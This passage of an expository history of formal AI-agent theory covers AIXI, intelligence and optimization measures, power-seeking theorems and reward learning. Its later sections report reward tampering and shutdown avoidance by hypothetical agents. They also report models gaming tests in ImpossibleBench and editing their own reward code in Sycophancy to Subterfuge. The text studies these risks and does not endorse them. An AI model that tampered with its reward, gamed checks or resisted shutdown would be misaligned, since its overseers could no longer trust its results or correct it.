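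The last two assumptions are also less plausible for limited machines. Towards AI's *Can Reinforcement Learning Agents Learn to Game The System?*, a summary for general readers, accepts that an AI with only a few possible actions may have no way to interfere with its reward, though internet access would give it many. It compares opposing a more capable AI to playing Go against AlphaGo.

Covering a camera lens does little harm in itself, but the agent's efforts to stop anyone from taking the paper away would be dangerous. Each additional precaution makes full reward slightly more certain, and the agent has no better use for its resources. It would end up competing with people for energy and materials, like the machine in Bostrom's example that keeps checking its paperclips. In an article published by The Decoder, Cohen and Hutter concluded that humanity would probably not survive the deployment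 of a sufficiently advanced reinforcement-learning agent. This conclusion depends on further precautions gaining the agent more reward than they lose it.

Cohen and colleagues discuss several remedies, including agents that copy people, agents that avoid risk, and agents that infer human goals from behaviour. They also discuss myopia, in which the agent looks only a short way ahead. If the agent in the example cared about only one step, the sheet of paper would be worth trying only when *p* was above 0.2. But an agent that ignores the future is of little use for long projects. Cohen and colleagues also consider quantilization, which Jessica Taylor developed at MIRI. A quantilizing agent picks at random from among the better ordinary actions instead of looking for the best one. So by 2022 Hutter was drawing on MIRI's work to analyse the faults of reward maximizers.

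### An agent outside its world

Critics of AIXI had long complained that it isn't part of the world it acts in. The agent plans as though it will still be there to choose its next action, whatever the programs in the AIXI equation predict. LessWrong writers often illustrate the problem with an anvil. AIXI can predict that after an anvil falls on its computer the screen will go dark and no more reward will arrive, but it can't represent that the anvil will destroy the process making the prediction.

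Predicting no reward is sometimes enough to keep AIXI safe, because when rewards lie between 0 and 1, nothing is worse than getting 0 forever. But AIXI has to learn that dropping an anvil on its computer would end its rewards, and it can't learn this by trying it. Small accidents might teach it that a broken wheel makes rewards harder to get. They don't give it a reason to protect its own computer above all other objects, because in its hypotheses its choices don't come from any object in the world.

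This weakens some of the arguments for danger more than others. It hardly affects the argument about the camera, because the camera is part of the environment and AIXI can represent it. Arguments about self-preservation are harder to apply to AIXI, and Ring and Orseau had to change the model to get their survival agents. Even in the changed model, only the agent's program is in the environment, and an infinitely fast computer outside the environment runs it.

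Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, describe AIXI as a dualist, like someone playing a video game who watches the screen and presses buttons but doesn't believe the game is simulating him. They study an alternative called joint AIXI, which treats its own actions as part of the history it has to explain, subject to the same rules as its observations.

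Wyeth and Hutter prove that joint AIXI may never reliably learn even a simple rule, such as that each observation repeats the agent's last action. Their proof applies to some sequences of actions that no computer could generate, and they don't know whether joint AIXI would ever choose one itself. A standard correction to its probabilities lets it learn any deterministic environment, but they don't expect this to extend easily to environments that involve chance.

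Wyeth and Hutter are more enthusiastic about a solution from MIRI, which they call excellent and "perhaps underappreciated". Ordinary AIXI can't include a copy of itself among its hypotheses. In 2015 Benja Fallenstein, Nate Soares and Jessica Taylor gave both the agent and its hypotheses access to a "reflective oracle", an imaginary device that answers questions about programs that can themselves consult it. This version of AIXI can represent other agents of its own kind, including the second copy in Yudkowsky's 2003 test, although it might still not cooperate. Its main limitation is that it still requires unlimited computing power. Wyeth and Hutter also mention decision theories by Dai and by Vanessa Kosoy. A grant from the Long-Term Future Fund, a charity fund in the effective altruism movement, partly paid for Wyeth and Hutter's work.

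*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) also addresses this gap. It calls AIXI a theoretical gold standard for a single agent that learns from reward, and develops a framework for several agents that learn about one another.

### AIXI without reward

In their other 2025 paper, on utility functions for AIXI, Wyeth and Hutter cite Cohen and colleagues for the claim that AIXI would arguably seek power at its creators' expense, whatever form of reward they chose. This is one of their reasons for replacing reward with a utility function that people can specify. They also point out that Hutter chose reward because reinforcement learning looked promising, but that developers now train frontier AI systems mainly to predict text, with reinforcement learning still playing an important part. They list earlier proposals by Orseau, Hibbard and Mennen. Mennen's is apparently the 2012 LessWrong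 post *A utility-maximizing varient of AIXI*.

The change causes a technical difficulty because some of AIXI's hypotheses are programs that stop printing partway through a history, and there is no general method to find and remove them. Suppose the coffee robot has delivered one cup. Programs with 80 per cent of the weight predict that it will finish the day with three cups, and the rest print nothing more. Those cases can be interpreted as the robot dying. If its utility is the number of cups delivered, its expected utility is then 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 1 = 2.6.

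The other interpretation is that the robot has no idea what will happen in those cases, and Wyeth and Hutter show how it could then plan for the worst. Nothing can undo a delivery, so the worst result is still one cup, and the answer is again 2.6. If its utility is instead the number of full cups on the desk at the end of the day, the worst result is zero, because someone might spill the first cup, and the answer is only 2.4. For ordinary AIXI, whose rewards add up and are never negative, the cautious calculation gives the standard result. With other utility functions, a designer has to choose between the two interpretations. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that a program's lack of output corresponds to a chance of death.

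The universal-AI school therefore no longer needs reward to define an ideal agent, but it still uses reward to measure intelligence. *From AGI to ASI* (June 2026) defines both AIXI and universal intelligence in terms of expected cumulative reward.

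## 2008–2026: attempts to test and repair the two measures

Legg and Hutter had argued that the choice of reference machine matters little, because a short program can translate between reasonable machines. In December 2008 Hibbard described machines on which a single environment determines almost the whole score.

### Rigging the reference machine

The rigged machine modifies an ordinary reference machine to favour one chosen environment, such as a chess opponent. It simulates that environment when its program is the single digit 1. If a program begins with *n* + 1 zeros, the rigged machine skips them and runs the rest as the ordinary machine would. Any other program runs for ever and produces nothing.

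Chess now has a complexity of one bit and a weight of ½, while every other environment needs at least *n* + 1 extra bits. Every agent's score therefore satisfies

$$\tfrac12 V_{\text{chess}}^\pi\ \le\ \Upsilon(\pi)\ <\ \tfrac12 V_{\text{chess}}^\pi+2^{-n}$$

If *n* is 20, all environments other than chess together add less than a millionth to the score. Deep Blue, which scores very low on an ordinary machine, comes close to the highest possible score on this one. Yet the translator that runs ordinary programs on the rigged machine is only a string of 21 zeros. The translator that runs the rigged machine's programs on an ordinary machine has to describe the chess opponent, so a ban on long translators would exclude the rigged machine only if the environment it favours were complex.

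Hibbard also questioned whether simple environments should count for more. Occam's razor is a reason to prefer short programs as answers, but the programs in this test are the problems to be solved, and longer ones tend to be harder. He tried a finite version in which the environments are machines with a limited number of internal states, and all machines with the same number of states count equally. He also required that no state ever recur, because the second law of thermodynamics suggests that the universe never repeats exactly.

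In that version every agent gets the same score, the average of the possible rewards. Each machine that gives a reward of 1 for some action in some state has a counterpart that is identical except that it gives 0 for that action in that state. The agent visits the state at most once, so it cannot tell from what it has seen which machine it is facing.

People learn in a world that never exactly repeats by recognizing similar situations. Hibbard therefore proposed drawing environments from programs in an ordinary programming language with numerical operations, where similar actions often have similar results. A minimum program length would keep a few tiny environments from dominating the score. His approach loses some generality, and someone still has to choose the language and the limits.

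### A test made of random programs

Legg and Veness (2011) treated the choice of reference machine as a practical problem. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, they chose a simple machine and checked whether the resulting scores made sense. They called their test the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient (AIQ).

The test avoids calculating Kolmogorov complexity by generating programs at random. If a coin toss decides each bit, a particular 10-bit program turns up about once in 1,024 draws and a particular 20-bit program about once in a million. Short programs therefore get more weight automatically. The tester draws *N* programs, runs the agent once in each, and averages the total rewards:

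$$\hat\Upsilon(\pi)=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\hat V_{p_i}^{\pi}$$

Legg and Veness used BF, a programming language with eight commands for moving along a tape, changing the symbol in a cell, reading, writing and looping. They added a ninth command that writes a random symbol. In each cycle, a program can read the agent's past actions, and it outputs an observation and a reward between −100 and 100. No general method can tell whether a program will ever stop, so they discarded any program that took more than 1,000 steps in a cycle. About 90 per cent stayed within the limit. One bit in each program determines whether to reverse the sign of its rewards, so an agent that acts at random has an expected score of zero.

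They tested six kinds of agent. In runs of 100,000 cycles the scores rose in this order:

| Agent, from lowest score to highest | How it chooses actions |
|---|---|
| Random | Picks any action with equal probability, and scores 0 |
| Freq | Usually takes the action with the best average reward, ignoring observations |
| Q(0) | Learns how much future reward to expect from each action after each observation |
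| Q(λ) | Does the same, but also gives earlier actions credit for later rewards |
| HLQ(λ) | Works like Q(λ), but adjusts its own learning rate |
| MC-AIXI | Approximates AIXI by learning a model of the environment and simulating possible futures |

Legg and Veness expected this order. In shorter runs, all the learning agents scored lower and MC-AIXI lost its lead, apparently because its more complex model takes longer to learn. When they let MC-AIXI simulate more futures before each action, its score rose consistently. Letting it use more history seemed to stop helping at a depth of 8, though the error bars were too wide to be sure.

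They also tried variations of the machine, using 2, 10 and 20 tape symbols instead of the usual 5, swapping the positions of the reward and the observation, and raising the limit on computation. None of these changes made a qualitative difference. They accepted Hibbard's point that bad machines exist, but took some hope from BF being the first and only machine they had tried.

However, these changes were mild. Legg and Veness expected a machine based on the programming language Lisp to favour environments built from lists, and one based on Prolog to favour logical rules, but they tested neither. All the agents except Random were reinforcement learners, so the results are weak evidence of how the test would rank other kinds of agent.

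People might do badly on Legg and Veness's test. Javier Insa-Cabrera and colleagues had given people and a simple Q-learning program a related test in small, randomly generated environments, and the people did no better than the program. Legg and Veness suspected that random patterns suit algorithms better than people. Their own test has a similar problem, because they found that many environments generated by programs of about 30 symbols seemed incomprehensible.

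### An agent that is afraid to move

In 2015 Jan Leike and Hutter proved a result more damaging to universal intelligence than Hibbard's. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* shows that any computable policy, however poor, can score as close as one likes to the maximum under a suitably chosen reference machine.

The choice of machine does little harm to a program that only predicts. The program receives the next symbol whether or not it predicted correctly, so it corrects its mistakes, and changing the machine adds only a bounded number of errors. But an agent usually has to take an action to find out what that action does. If its prior gives a high probability to a bad result, the agent may never try the action and so never learn that the prior was wrong.

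Leike and Hutter use this to construct what they call a dogmatic prior. Take the coffee robot and the policy of standing still. Let *ξ* be the ordinary mixture of all computable environments, weighted by simplicity. Define a new environment, *ν*, that behaves exactly like *ξ* as long as the robot stands still. The first time the robot moves, *ν* sends it to hell, where every later reward is 0. Then combine the two:

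$$\xi'=\tfrac12\,\nu+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi$$

where *ε* is a small positive number. This is still a legitimate prior for AIXI, because every computable environment keeps some weight.

While the robot stands still, *ν* and *ξ* make identical predictions, so no observation can shift the weight from one to the other. Suppose *ε* is 0.01, and the robot would earn 5 per cent of the maximum reward by standing still, because somebody occasionally presses the button anyway. The robot assigns a probability of 1/1.01, or about 99 per cent, to going to hell if it moves. Even if moving earned it the full reward in all other cases, its expected reward would be less than 0.01. This is lower than the 0.05 it expects from standing still, so it stays where it is. It will consider moving only if its expected reward from standing still falls to about 0.01 or below.

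An AIXI with this prior behaves like a robot that does nothing, so doing nothing must score close to the maximum when *ξ′* sets the weights. The same AIXI can score close to the minimum on an ordinary machine. Ordinary AIXI can also score almost zero if the measure gives nearly all the weight to an environment in which AIXI's first action leads to hell and every other first action leads to heaven.

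Requiring short translators doesn't exclude these machines. With *ε* at 0.01, the rigged machine can run the ordinary machine's programs with 7 extra bits. In the other direction, the translator has to contain a description of the policy, but a policy like "stand still" takes very few bits to describe. Leike and Hutter call such machines unnatural, but they have no general definition of a natural machine. The physicist Markus Müller tried in 2010 to derive a definition from how easily universal machines simulate one another, but his calculation has no stable solution.

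The theorem that Legg and Hutter had cited in AIXI's favour doesn't solve the problem either, because it applies only to sets of environments in which a single policy eventually does as well as possible in every one. The set of all computable environments doesn't meet that condition. Tor Lattimore, another of Hutter's colleagues, designed an agent called BayesExp that explores more than AIXI does. Its average performance approaches the optimum whichever machine one chooses, but to achieve this it must try actions that it considers very likely to be harmful or dangerous. An agent can also meet this standard by falling into a trap, because nothing it does there could earn more reward.

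The claim that "AIXI is the most intelligent agent" is therefore incomplete until someone names the reference machine, much as "the train is moving" is incomplete without a frame of reference. This doesn't prove that BF or any other familiar language is a bad reference machine.

### Skill and how a system acquired it

In 2019 François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, argued that intelligence should not be measured by skill. Developers can improve a system's skill at almost any fixed task by building in more knowledge or supplying more practice, but the system may be no better at new tasks. Chollet defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill across a range of tasks, given its built-in knowledge, its experience and how unfamiliar the tasks are.

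Suppose two robots can each make good coffee with nine out of ten unfamiliar machines. One learned this from 20 machines and the other from 20,000. Their skill is the same, but Chollet would call the first robot more intelligent, provided it didn't start with more knowledge.

Universal intelligence already favours fast learners, but it doesn't penalise an agent for what it knew before the test. Leike and Hutter point out that if later rewards count for little, an agent could score almost as well as AIXI without learning anything, by storing AIXI's first *k* actions for every possible history in a table. Legg and Hutter were willing to call a successful lookup table intelligent, so this is a disagreement about what "intelligent" should mean, which mathematics can't settle.

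Chollet's measure is closer to Yudkowsky's, but it adjusts for knowledge and experience instead of dividing by computing power and other resources. They would judge Deep Blue differently, because Yudkowsky left its programmers out of the comparison, while Chollet would attribute much of its skill to their intelligence.

### Robustness instead of rarity

Later work on optimization power mostly concerns the weights that represent what would have happened without optimization. Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020) does not use these weights. Flint considers a physical system as a whole and calls it an optimizing system if it tends to move from a large set of starting states, the basin of attraction, towards a much smaller target set, and continues to do so even when disturbed.

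One of his examples is a program that finds the square root of 2 by repeatedly improving a guess. If someone overwrites the guess while the program is running, it continues from the new number and still arrives at 1.414. Most software would crash or give a wrong answer. Similarly, if someone removes a wall from a half-built house at night, the builders put it back the next day. But if someone nudges a moving billiard ball, the balls come to rest in a different arrangement.

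In the example of the lamp with 40 switches, two programs can score the same number of bits but differ in robustness, in Flint's sense. One program goes through the switches once and stops. The other keeps cycling through them, testing each switch again. Both reach the best setting and score 40 bits, but if a visitor then flips a switch, only the second program corrects it.

Yudkowsky had mentioned a similar condition to Legg, but Flint made it the centre of his definition. He also dropped the division between the thing that optimizes and the thing it works on. A robot moving a vase fits that division, but a growing tree doesn't, because no one part of the tree makes the rest grow. Flint's definition lets him deal with two puzzles from Daniel Filan, another alignment researcher. A bottle cap keeps water in an improbably small region, but nothing brings back a drop that gets out, so the cap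 doesn't count as an optimizer. A liver helps a person earn money, but the optimizing system is the person together with the economy, and Flint sees no reason to single out one organ.

Flint's definition also counts a ball rolling to the bottom of a valley as optimization, although a rolling stone fails Yudkowsky's message-length test. Flint accepts this and treats optimization as a matter of degree. For example, if the system also includes a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom, it can cope with a fence across the slope. But he doesn't combine the size and variety of the disturbances into one number, so it may be impossible to rank two systems that withstand different kinds of disturbance. The definition also fits poorly when a program calculates the answer in a single step, because there is no path to disturb.

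### Searching and steering

In *Selection vs Control* (2019), Abram Demski argued that "optimization" covers two different activities. In selection, a process can try many candidates, evaluate each one, and keep the best, as the program that tests settings of the lamp does. In control, a system acts in the world, and only one course of events happens. Demski's example is a heat-seeking missile, which can't fly every possible route and then choose among them.

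Counting bits works well for selection because the set of candidates is explicit, the program has a rule for scoring them, and one can compare its final choice with a random candidate. For control, the alternatives never happened, so an observer has to decide which ones to count and how likely they were. The coffee robot's 8 bits, for example, depended on the assumption that all possible states of the office had equal weight. The controller also needn't contain an explicit goal.

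Many systems both select and control. A chess program selects when it searches through possible moves, and controls when it plays a move that it can't take back. Demski pointed out that the search can be measured by how good the chosen move looks in the program's own model, and the play by what happens on the board. If the model is bad, the program may search excellently but play poorly. He said he was still somewhat confused about the distinction, and wondered whether it separates kinds of system or only ways of analysing them.

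The question of what to compare a controller with came up again in the comments under *Towards Measures of Optimisation*. One commenter imagined two buttons, one that produces the best possible world and one that produces a taco. Both are equally easy to press, but the first scores vastly more bits. Making unlikely outcomes count for more could help, since a taco is harder to get in a desert than in Berkeley, but the commenter thought that working out those likelihoods was essentially the whole problem. Yudkowsky's example of a friend driving to the airport raises the same difficulty. Anyone who knows the friend expects the drive to end at the airport, so to give the friend credit one has to imagine the same journey with only the friend's competence removed.

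### Bits of utility

John Wentworth looked for a version that accounts for how much better one outcome is than another. His 2021 post *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization* treats optimizing a system as reducing the number of bits needed to describe its state in a particular code. Better outcomes have shorter codewords in this code, so making the world better shortens its description.

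The robot can take the stairs, which give one cup for certain, or the lift, which gives three cups with probability 0.4 and none otherwise. Suppose the code gives each outcome a probability proportional to 2 to the power of its utility. The probabilities for none, one and three cups are then 1/11, 2/11 and 8/11, and the ideal codewords are about 3.46, 2.46 and 0.46 bits long. The expected length is 2.46 bits for the stairs and 2.26 for the lift, so the robot takes the lift. Maximising expected utility leads to the same choice, because each codeword's length is a constant minus the outcome's utility.

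*Towards Measures of Optimisation* points out that each bit saved is just a unit of utility renamed. If the robot counts every cup as 10, its preferences stay the same, but the lift's advantage grows from 0.2 bits to 2. Wentworth's result connects two branches of mathematics, but it doesn't give a scale for comparing different agents.

A follow-up in August 2023 asked whether any measure could do better. Let *p* be the probabilities of the outcomes by default, *q* the probabilities after the agent acts, and *u* its utility function. The follow-up set these conditions for a score *OP(p, q, u)*:

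1. It changes continuously with *p*, *q* and *u*.
2. Multiplying all utilities by the same positive number doesn't change it.
3. Adding the same number to all utilities doesn't change it.
4. It is zero if expected utility under *q* is the same as under *p*.
5. It is higher for one action than for another if expected utility is higher.
6. If an agent picks between two actions at random, its score is the average of their scores, weighted by the probabilities.

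A measure can meet all six conditions only if it has the form

$$OP(p,q,u)=\frac{E_q[u]-E_p[u]}{s(p,u)}$$

where *s* is a positive unit of measurement that may depend on the default and on the utility function, but not on what the agent did. In other words, the score is simply the gain in expected utility. The proof is short. Condition 6 means that the score is an average of scores for single outcomes. By condition 5, those scores rank every gamble as the utilities do, and von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem then makes them a rescaled copy of the utilities.

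(The result needs one restriction. Suppose we shrink all the utilities towards zero. By condition 2 the score stays the same, but by conditions 1 and 4 it must approach zero. The six conditions therefore contradict one another unless we exclude agents that are indifferent between all outcomes.)

Yudkowsky's measure, in bits, fails conditions 1, 4 and 5. Suppose no coffee, good coffee and excellent coffee are equally likely by default and have utilities of 0, 3 and 4. A robot that always makes good coffee has an expected utility of 3 and scores log₂(3/2), or 0.58 bits. A robot that makes excellent coffee half the time and none otherwise has a lower expected utility, 2, but a higher average score, 0.79 bits. This is a fault only if the measure is supposed to follow expected utility, and Yudkowsky didn't intend it to.

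Scott Garrabrant, Demski's co-author on other work, suggested dropping condition 6. His version finds the smallest change to the default probabilities that would produce an expected utility at least as high as the agent's, measuring the change by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the distance between distributions. An agent then gets no credit for changes it didn't need to make. But the version in the follow-up measures the distance from the default to the new distribution, which is infinite if the new distribution rules out an outcome that was possible under the default. A robot that raises its chance of the best outcome from one-half to certainty would therefore get an infinite score, while Yudkowsky's measure gives it one bit.

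### Kosoy's hybrid

Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher whose work on decision theory Wyeth and Hutter mention, combined ideas from both measures. Her definition scores an agent by how rarely a policy drawn from a simplicity prior would do as well:

$$g(\pi)=-\log_2\Pr_{\pi'\sim P}\big[\,E[U\mid\pi']\ \ge\ E[U\mid\pi]\,\big]$$

*P* is a simplicity prior over policies, *U* is a utility function, and the expectations use some fixed beliefs about the environment. If one random policy in 1,024 does at least as well as the agent, the agent scores 10 bits.

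Kosoy's measure takes the logarithm and the comparison with a random draw from Yudkowsky, and the policy and the simplicity prior from the universal-AI school. Kosoy uses the prior to set the distribution for the random draw, whereas Legg and Hutter used it to weight environments. Her utility function, like Yudkowsky's, needn't be a reward signal.

This deals with Toby's example, in which printing ten million zeros scores more bits than composing a song. If the shortest program that prints the zeros is 50 bits long, at least one random program in 2⁵⁰ prints them, so the score is at most 50. Programs that produce a nice song are much longer and rarer, so the composer can score higher, as Toby thought it should. Adding switches to the lamp also hardly raises the hill-climber's score, because the same short program still works.

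The same reasoning limits every agent's score to the length of the shortest program for its policy, because that policy is one of the possible draws. A short program would therefore get a low score even if it learned to do almost anything. AIXI-tl is a fairly short program of this kind, if *t* and *l* are easy to write down, though it needs an enormous amount of computing. One could use a prior that also penalizes running time, as Legg and Hutter suggested for practical tests of their measure.

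The choice of reference machine remains a problem, since a machine with a one-bit program for some policy would limit that policy's score to one bit. The score also depends on the chosen beliefs and utility function. Unlike universal intelligence, it doesn't add up results over many goals, so an agent that is good at only one kind of goal could still score high.

### Successors and current models

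*Active Inference Agency Formalization, Metrics, and Convergence Assessments* (Kapelko, 2026) proposes a measure of agency, which isn't quite the same as intelligence or optimization. Kapelko's ideal agent balances curiosity, a drive to seek out what it predicts badly, with empowerment, a drive to keep many options open and have reliable control over what happens. A system counts as more agentic the closer its implied reward function is to the ideal agent's, after a correction for differences that don't affect behaviour.

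In support, Kapelko lists six instrumental goals, including self-preservation and acquiring resources, and matches each to one or both drives. He concedes that nobody has a complete list of such goals and that the definition has a weak formal basis. Using the metric on a trained model requires knowing the reward function its behaviour implies, which he doesn't work out for any model.

No published evaluation of a current frontier model appears to report universal intelligence, AIQ or optimization power in bits. *From AGI to ASI* uses universal intelligence as a definition, not a test. One obstacle is the amount of computation required. An AIQ score from 10,000 programs with 100,000 cycles each requires a billion decisions, and MC-AIXI was already too slow for that many programs in 2011. To measure optimization power, an evaluator would have to decide what the model prefers and what would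 have happened without it. Chollet's approach has had more practical influence. He published ARC, a set of coloured-grid puzzles in which a system has to work out a new rule from a few examples, and AI developers report their models' results on later versions.

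## 2018–2026: whether trained AI systems are maximizers

Omohundro expected self-improving machines to acquire utility functions, and Cohen and Hutter analysed agents that plan to collect reward. But developers of today's AI systems train neural networks by adjusting huge numbers of internal settings to improve the outputs, without writing a goal into the network. Since 2018, several researchers who take AI risk seriously have asked whether such a network maximizes anything.

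### Utility functions that fit any behaviour

In writing on AI, "coherence arguments" are arguments that capable agents will become consistent because inconsistency wastes resources, as with the robot that rides the lift until its battery runs out. In *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018), the AI researcher Rohin Shah accepts much of this. He agrees that we shouldn't expect to catch a superintelligent agent being incoherent, because it could notice any failure that we could.

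But a coherent agent may do anything at all. Take any policy *π*, however pointless, and define a utility function over whole histories:

$$U(h)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if every action in } h \text{ is the one } \pi \text{ would take}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Because the policy *π* maximizes *U*, a robot that only twitches its wheels in a fixed pattern is a perfect utility maximizer. So is the robot in the lift, if its utility function rewards riding in circles all day. We therefore can't tell whether an AI will resist shutdown just from knowing that it maximizes some utility function.

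Shah also considers the theorem in a world without chance, where the AI could predict everything. There, von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms require little more than a consistent ranking of outcomes, and it would be very odd if that were enough to make an AI kill everyone.

In *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, Ronny Fernandez calls the argument technically sound but thinks it misses an important connection between coherence and goals. Yudkowsky's 2008 message-length test suggests one such connection. Calling an AI a maximizer is informative if its utility function is much simpler than the behaviour it explains. By this test, the twitching robot wouldn't count as wanting to twitch, but "it wants to win at chess" is a short description that rules out most of the moves a chess program could make.

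The argument for danger also has to assume that the AI cares about outcomes, such as how much coffee there is, rather than its own movements. Training could make this assumption true. Reinforcement learning usually grades results, so a network that rode in circles would score badly and training would change it. This argument is reasonable, but it relies on facts about training, which experiments can check, rather than on the theorem. Shah thought people would probably build goal-directed systems, but he objected to presenting that expectation as a mathematical result.

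Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, sees coherence as a pressure on agents, which is a weaker claim than the one Shah attacked. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* likewise accepts that coherence is logically consistent with any behaviour, and considers what would follow if AI systems tended to become more coherent. The direction of such a pressure depends on what the agent values at the start. For example, a robot that likes particular floors has a reason to sort out its preferences and save its battery, while a robot that likes riding the lift does not.

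### The power-seeking theorem

Alex Turner, then a doctoral student at Oregon State University, expressed Omohundro's and Bostrom's claim about convergent means mathematically. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) consider agents whose reward depends only on the state of the world, which excludes Shah's twitching robot. They ask how many such agents would do best by avoiding shutdown.

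Suppose a robot stands at a junction. If it goes left, a technician will switch it off permanently. If it goes right, it can reach the kitchen and the garden and settle in either one forever. The best policy is the one with the highest average reward in the long run. We can assign rewards of 1, 2 and 3 to "off", "kitchen" and "garden" in six ways. "Off" gets the highest reward in two of them, and in the other four the best policy is to go right. If there were 1,000 places to settle instead of two, "off" would get the highest reward in only one in 1,001 assignments.

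This kind of counting is what Turner and colleagues mean by "most" reward functions. They take any reward function, shuffle which states get which rewards, and compare how many of the shuffled versions favour each action. They define an agent's power in a state *s* as its average ability to achieve different goals from there:

$$\text{POWER}(s)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbf{E}_R\big[V_R^*(s)-R(s)\big]$$

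*R* is a reward function drawn at random, *V\*_R(s)* is the highest expected total reward that any policy can achieve from *s* onwards, and *γ* is the discount on later rewards. The formula subtracts *R(s)* because the agent has no control over being in *s*, and the fraction in front turns the total into an average. If every state's reward is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1, the power of the "off" state is ½, because the robot can get only that state's reward. The power of the corridor is ⅔, the average of the higher of two such numbers.

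The general theorem assumes that the environment has a finite number of states, that the agent knows which one it is in, and that its policy is exactly optimal. The result about shutdown also assumes that the agent maximizes its long-run average reward. Finally, the larger set of final possibilities has to contain a copy of the smaller one, meaning that swapping some states turns the smaller set into part of the larger. Shutdown easily meets this condition because it is a single state with no way out. In the game Pac-Man, running into a ghost leads to one "game over" screen, while the player can reach thousands of other lasting patterns by staying alive. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, though few of them resemble the game's actual score.

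Turner and colleagues also have a result for agents that discount the future, but it requires symmetries that few environments have. They point out that the theorem describes where an optimal agent ends up, not how it gets there, and they give an example in which gaining power is a detour for most reward functions. They conjecture that an agent's power would often come at other people's expense, but they don't prove it.

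In the example of the three office robots, expected utility theory couldn't determine how often disabling the switch would be worthwhile. The theorem gives a kind of answer by counting all the shuffled reward functions equally. But designers try to specify good reward functions rather than picking one at random. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this but add that it may still be hard to find a reward function that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking.

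Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extended the theorems from optimal agents to a wide range of "retargetable" decision procedures, which a change of settings can redirect towards different outcomes. Turner at first predicted that most possible formal objectives would give a highly intelligent AI an incentive to take over the world. He also estimated that, unless AI research changed course, there was about a 70 per cent chance that unaligned AI would wipe out humanity within fifty years.

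Even so, he already doubted that people should build maximizers. In a 2021 interview on the AI safety podcast AXRP, he said that maximizing an objective seemed an "unnatural or improper frame" for getting the properties we want from a powerful AI. He later warned against applying his theorems to trained systems. The theorems assume a policy that is optimal for a given reward function, but a trained network may be far from optimal, and its behaviour may not follow the reward function at all once training ends.

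### What reward does during training

*Risks from Learned Optimization*, a 2019 paper by Evan Hubinger and four colleagues, distinguished the objective that training uses to select a network from any objective that the network itself pursues. Training can only compare networks by their behaviour, so it cannot select between two goals that lead to the same behaviour in every training example.

Suppose the office robot learns its job in a building where all the coffee cups are red. The trained network might aim to get the colleague to press the button, to make sure she has coffee, or to move red objects to her desk. All three goals earn the same reward in training. But if she then buys blue cups, only the network that aims to move red objects stops delivering coffee, and if a book falls on the button, only the one that aims to have her press it stops.

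Langosco and colleagues (2022) trained an agent on video game levels with a coin at the far end, and rewarded it for reaching the coin. When they moved the coin elsewhere, the agent often ran past it to the end of the level. It still played competently, but it seemed to have learned to reach the end of the level rather than the coin.

Turner made a related argument in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). He defined a "reward optimizer" as an agent that gets a lot of reward and would reliably choose reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward. For example, it would rather get the reward for eating pizza than eat the pizza. He thought many people expected advanced AI systems trained by reinforcement learning to become reward optimizers, and he strongly disagreed.

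His reason was the way the common training methods work. In the simplest version, after the network takes an action *a* in situation *s* and receives reward *R*, the training program changes the network's settings *θ* by

$$\Delta\theta=\alpha\,R\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$$

where *π_θ(a | s)* is the probability that the network takes that action and *α* controls the size of the change. The gradient ∇ gives the direction that makes the action more likely next time, and the reward determines how far to go in that direction.

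Suppose a robot has a single setting *θ*, and its probability of fetching coffee is 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). At *θ* = 0 the probability is 50 per cent. If the robot fetches coffee and gets a reward of 1, then with *α* = 1, *θ* rises to 0.5 and the probability to about 62 per cent. The robot hasn't predicted the reward or compared it with anything, and it doesn't need an internal representation of the button.

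AIXI would work out in advance that putting a book on the button brings reward. With the update above, the robot has to put the book there at least once before training can reinforce the action. Until then, training mostly strengthens whatever led it to fetch coffee. Turner concluded that reward shapes a network's computations, and that we shouldn't assume reward describes what the network values.

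In September 2023, Turner added a note limiting the post to "model-free policy gradient" methods, which work like the example. According to the LessWrong question *when is reward ever the optimization target*, the writer Gwern Branwen argued that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement-learning algorithms. MC-AIXI, for instance, pursues predicted reward by design. Turner's argument is most convincing for networks that learn habits from reward without planning for it, and a developer could add planning to them later.

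Turner has since withdrawn one of his supporting arguments. He had reasoned that a network would have no concept of reward early in training, so training couldn't reinforce a desire for it. But a language model is trained on a lot of text about reward, including stories of AIs that seek it, before reinforcement learning begins. He now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022, though he still expects that ordinary training won't produce it spontaneously.

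### Evidence from trained models

Language models trained by reinforcement learning find ways to score well without doing what their developers wanted. A coding model may write the expected answers into a program instead of solving the problem. In ImpossibleBench, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini changed the automatic tests for programming tasks to contradict the written instructions. A model could pass these tests only by ignoring the instructions, and leading models often passed.

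Impossible tests separate following the instructions from passing the tests, but they don't isolate the pursuit of reward, because passing tests usually earned the reward in training. When a model passes an impossible test, its goal may be to get reward or to pass tests, or it may just have a habit of changing code until the tests stop failing.

Reward tampering is more direct evidence that a model pursues the reward signal itself. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), researchers at Anthropic trained a model on a series of tasks where it could cheat, in ways ranging from flattery to altering a checklist, and then let it edit the code that calculated its reward. It did so in well under 1 per cent of roughly 33,000 trials. Turner counts this as support for his view, because a reward optimizer would have taken such an obvious chance nearly every time. But the experiment also showed that a model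 trained on milder cheating can occasionally tamper with its reward without being trained to.

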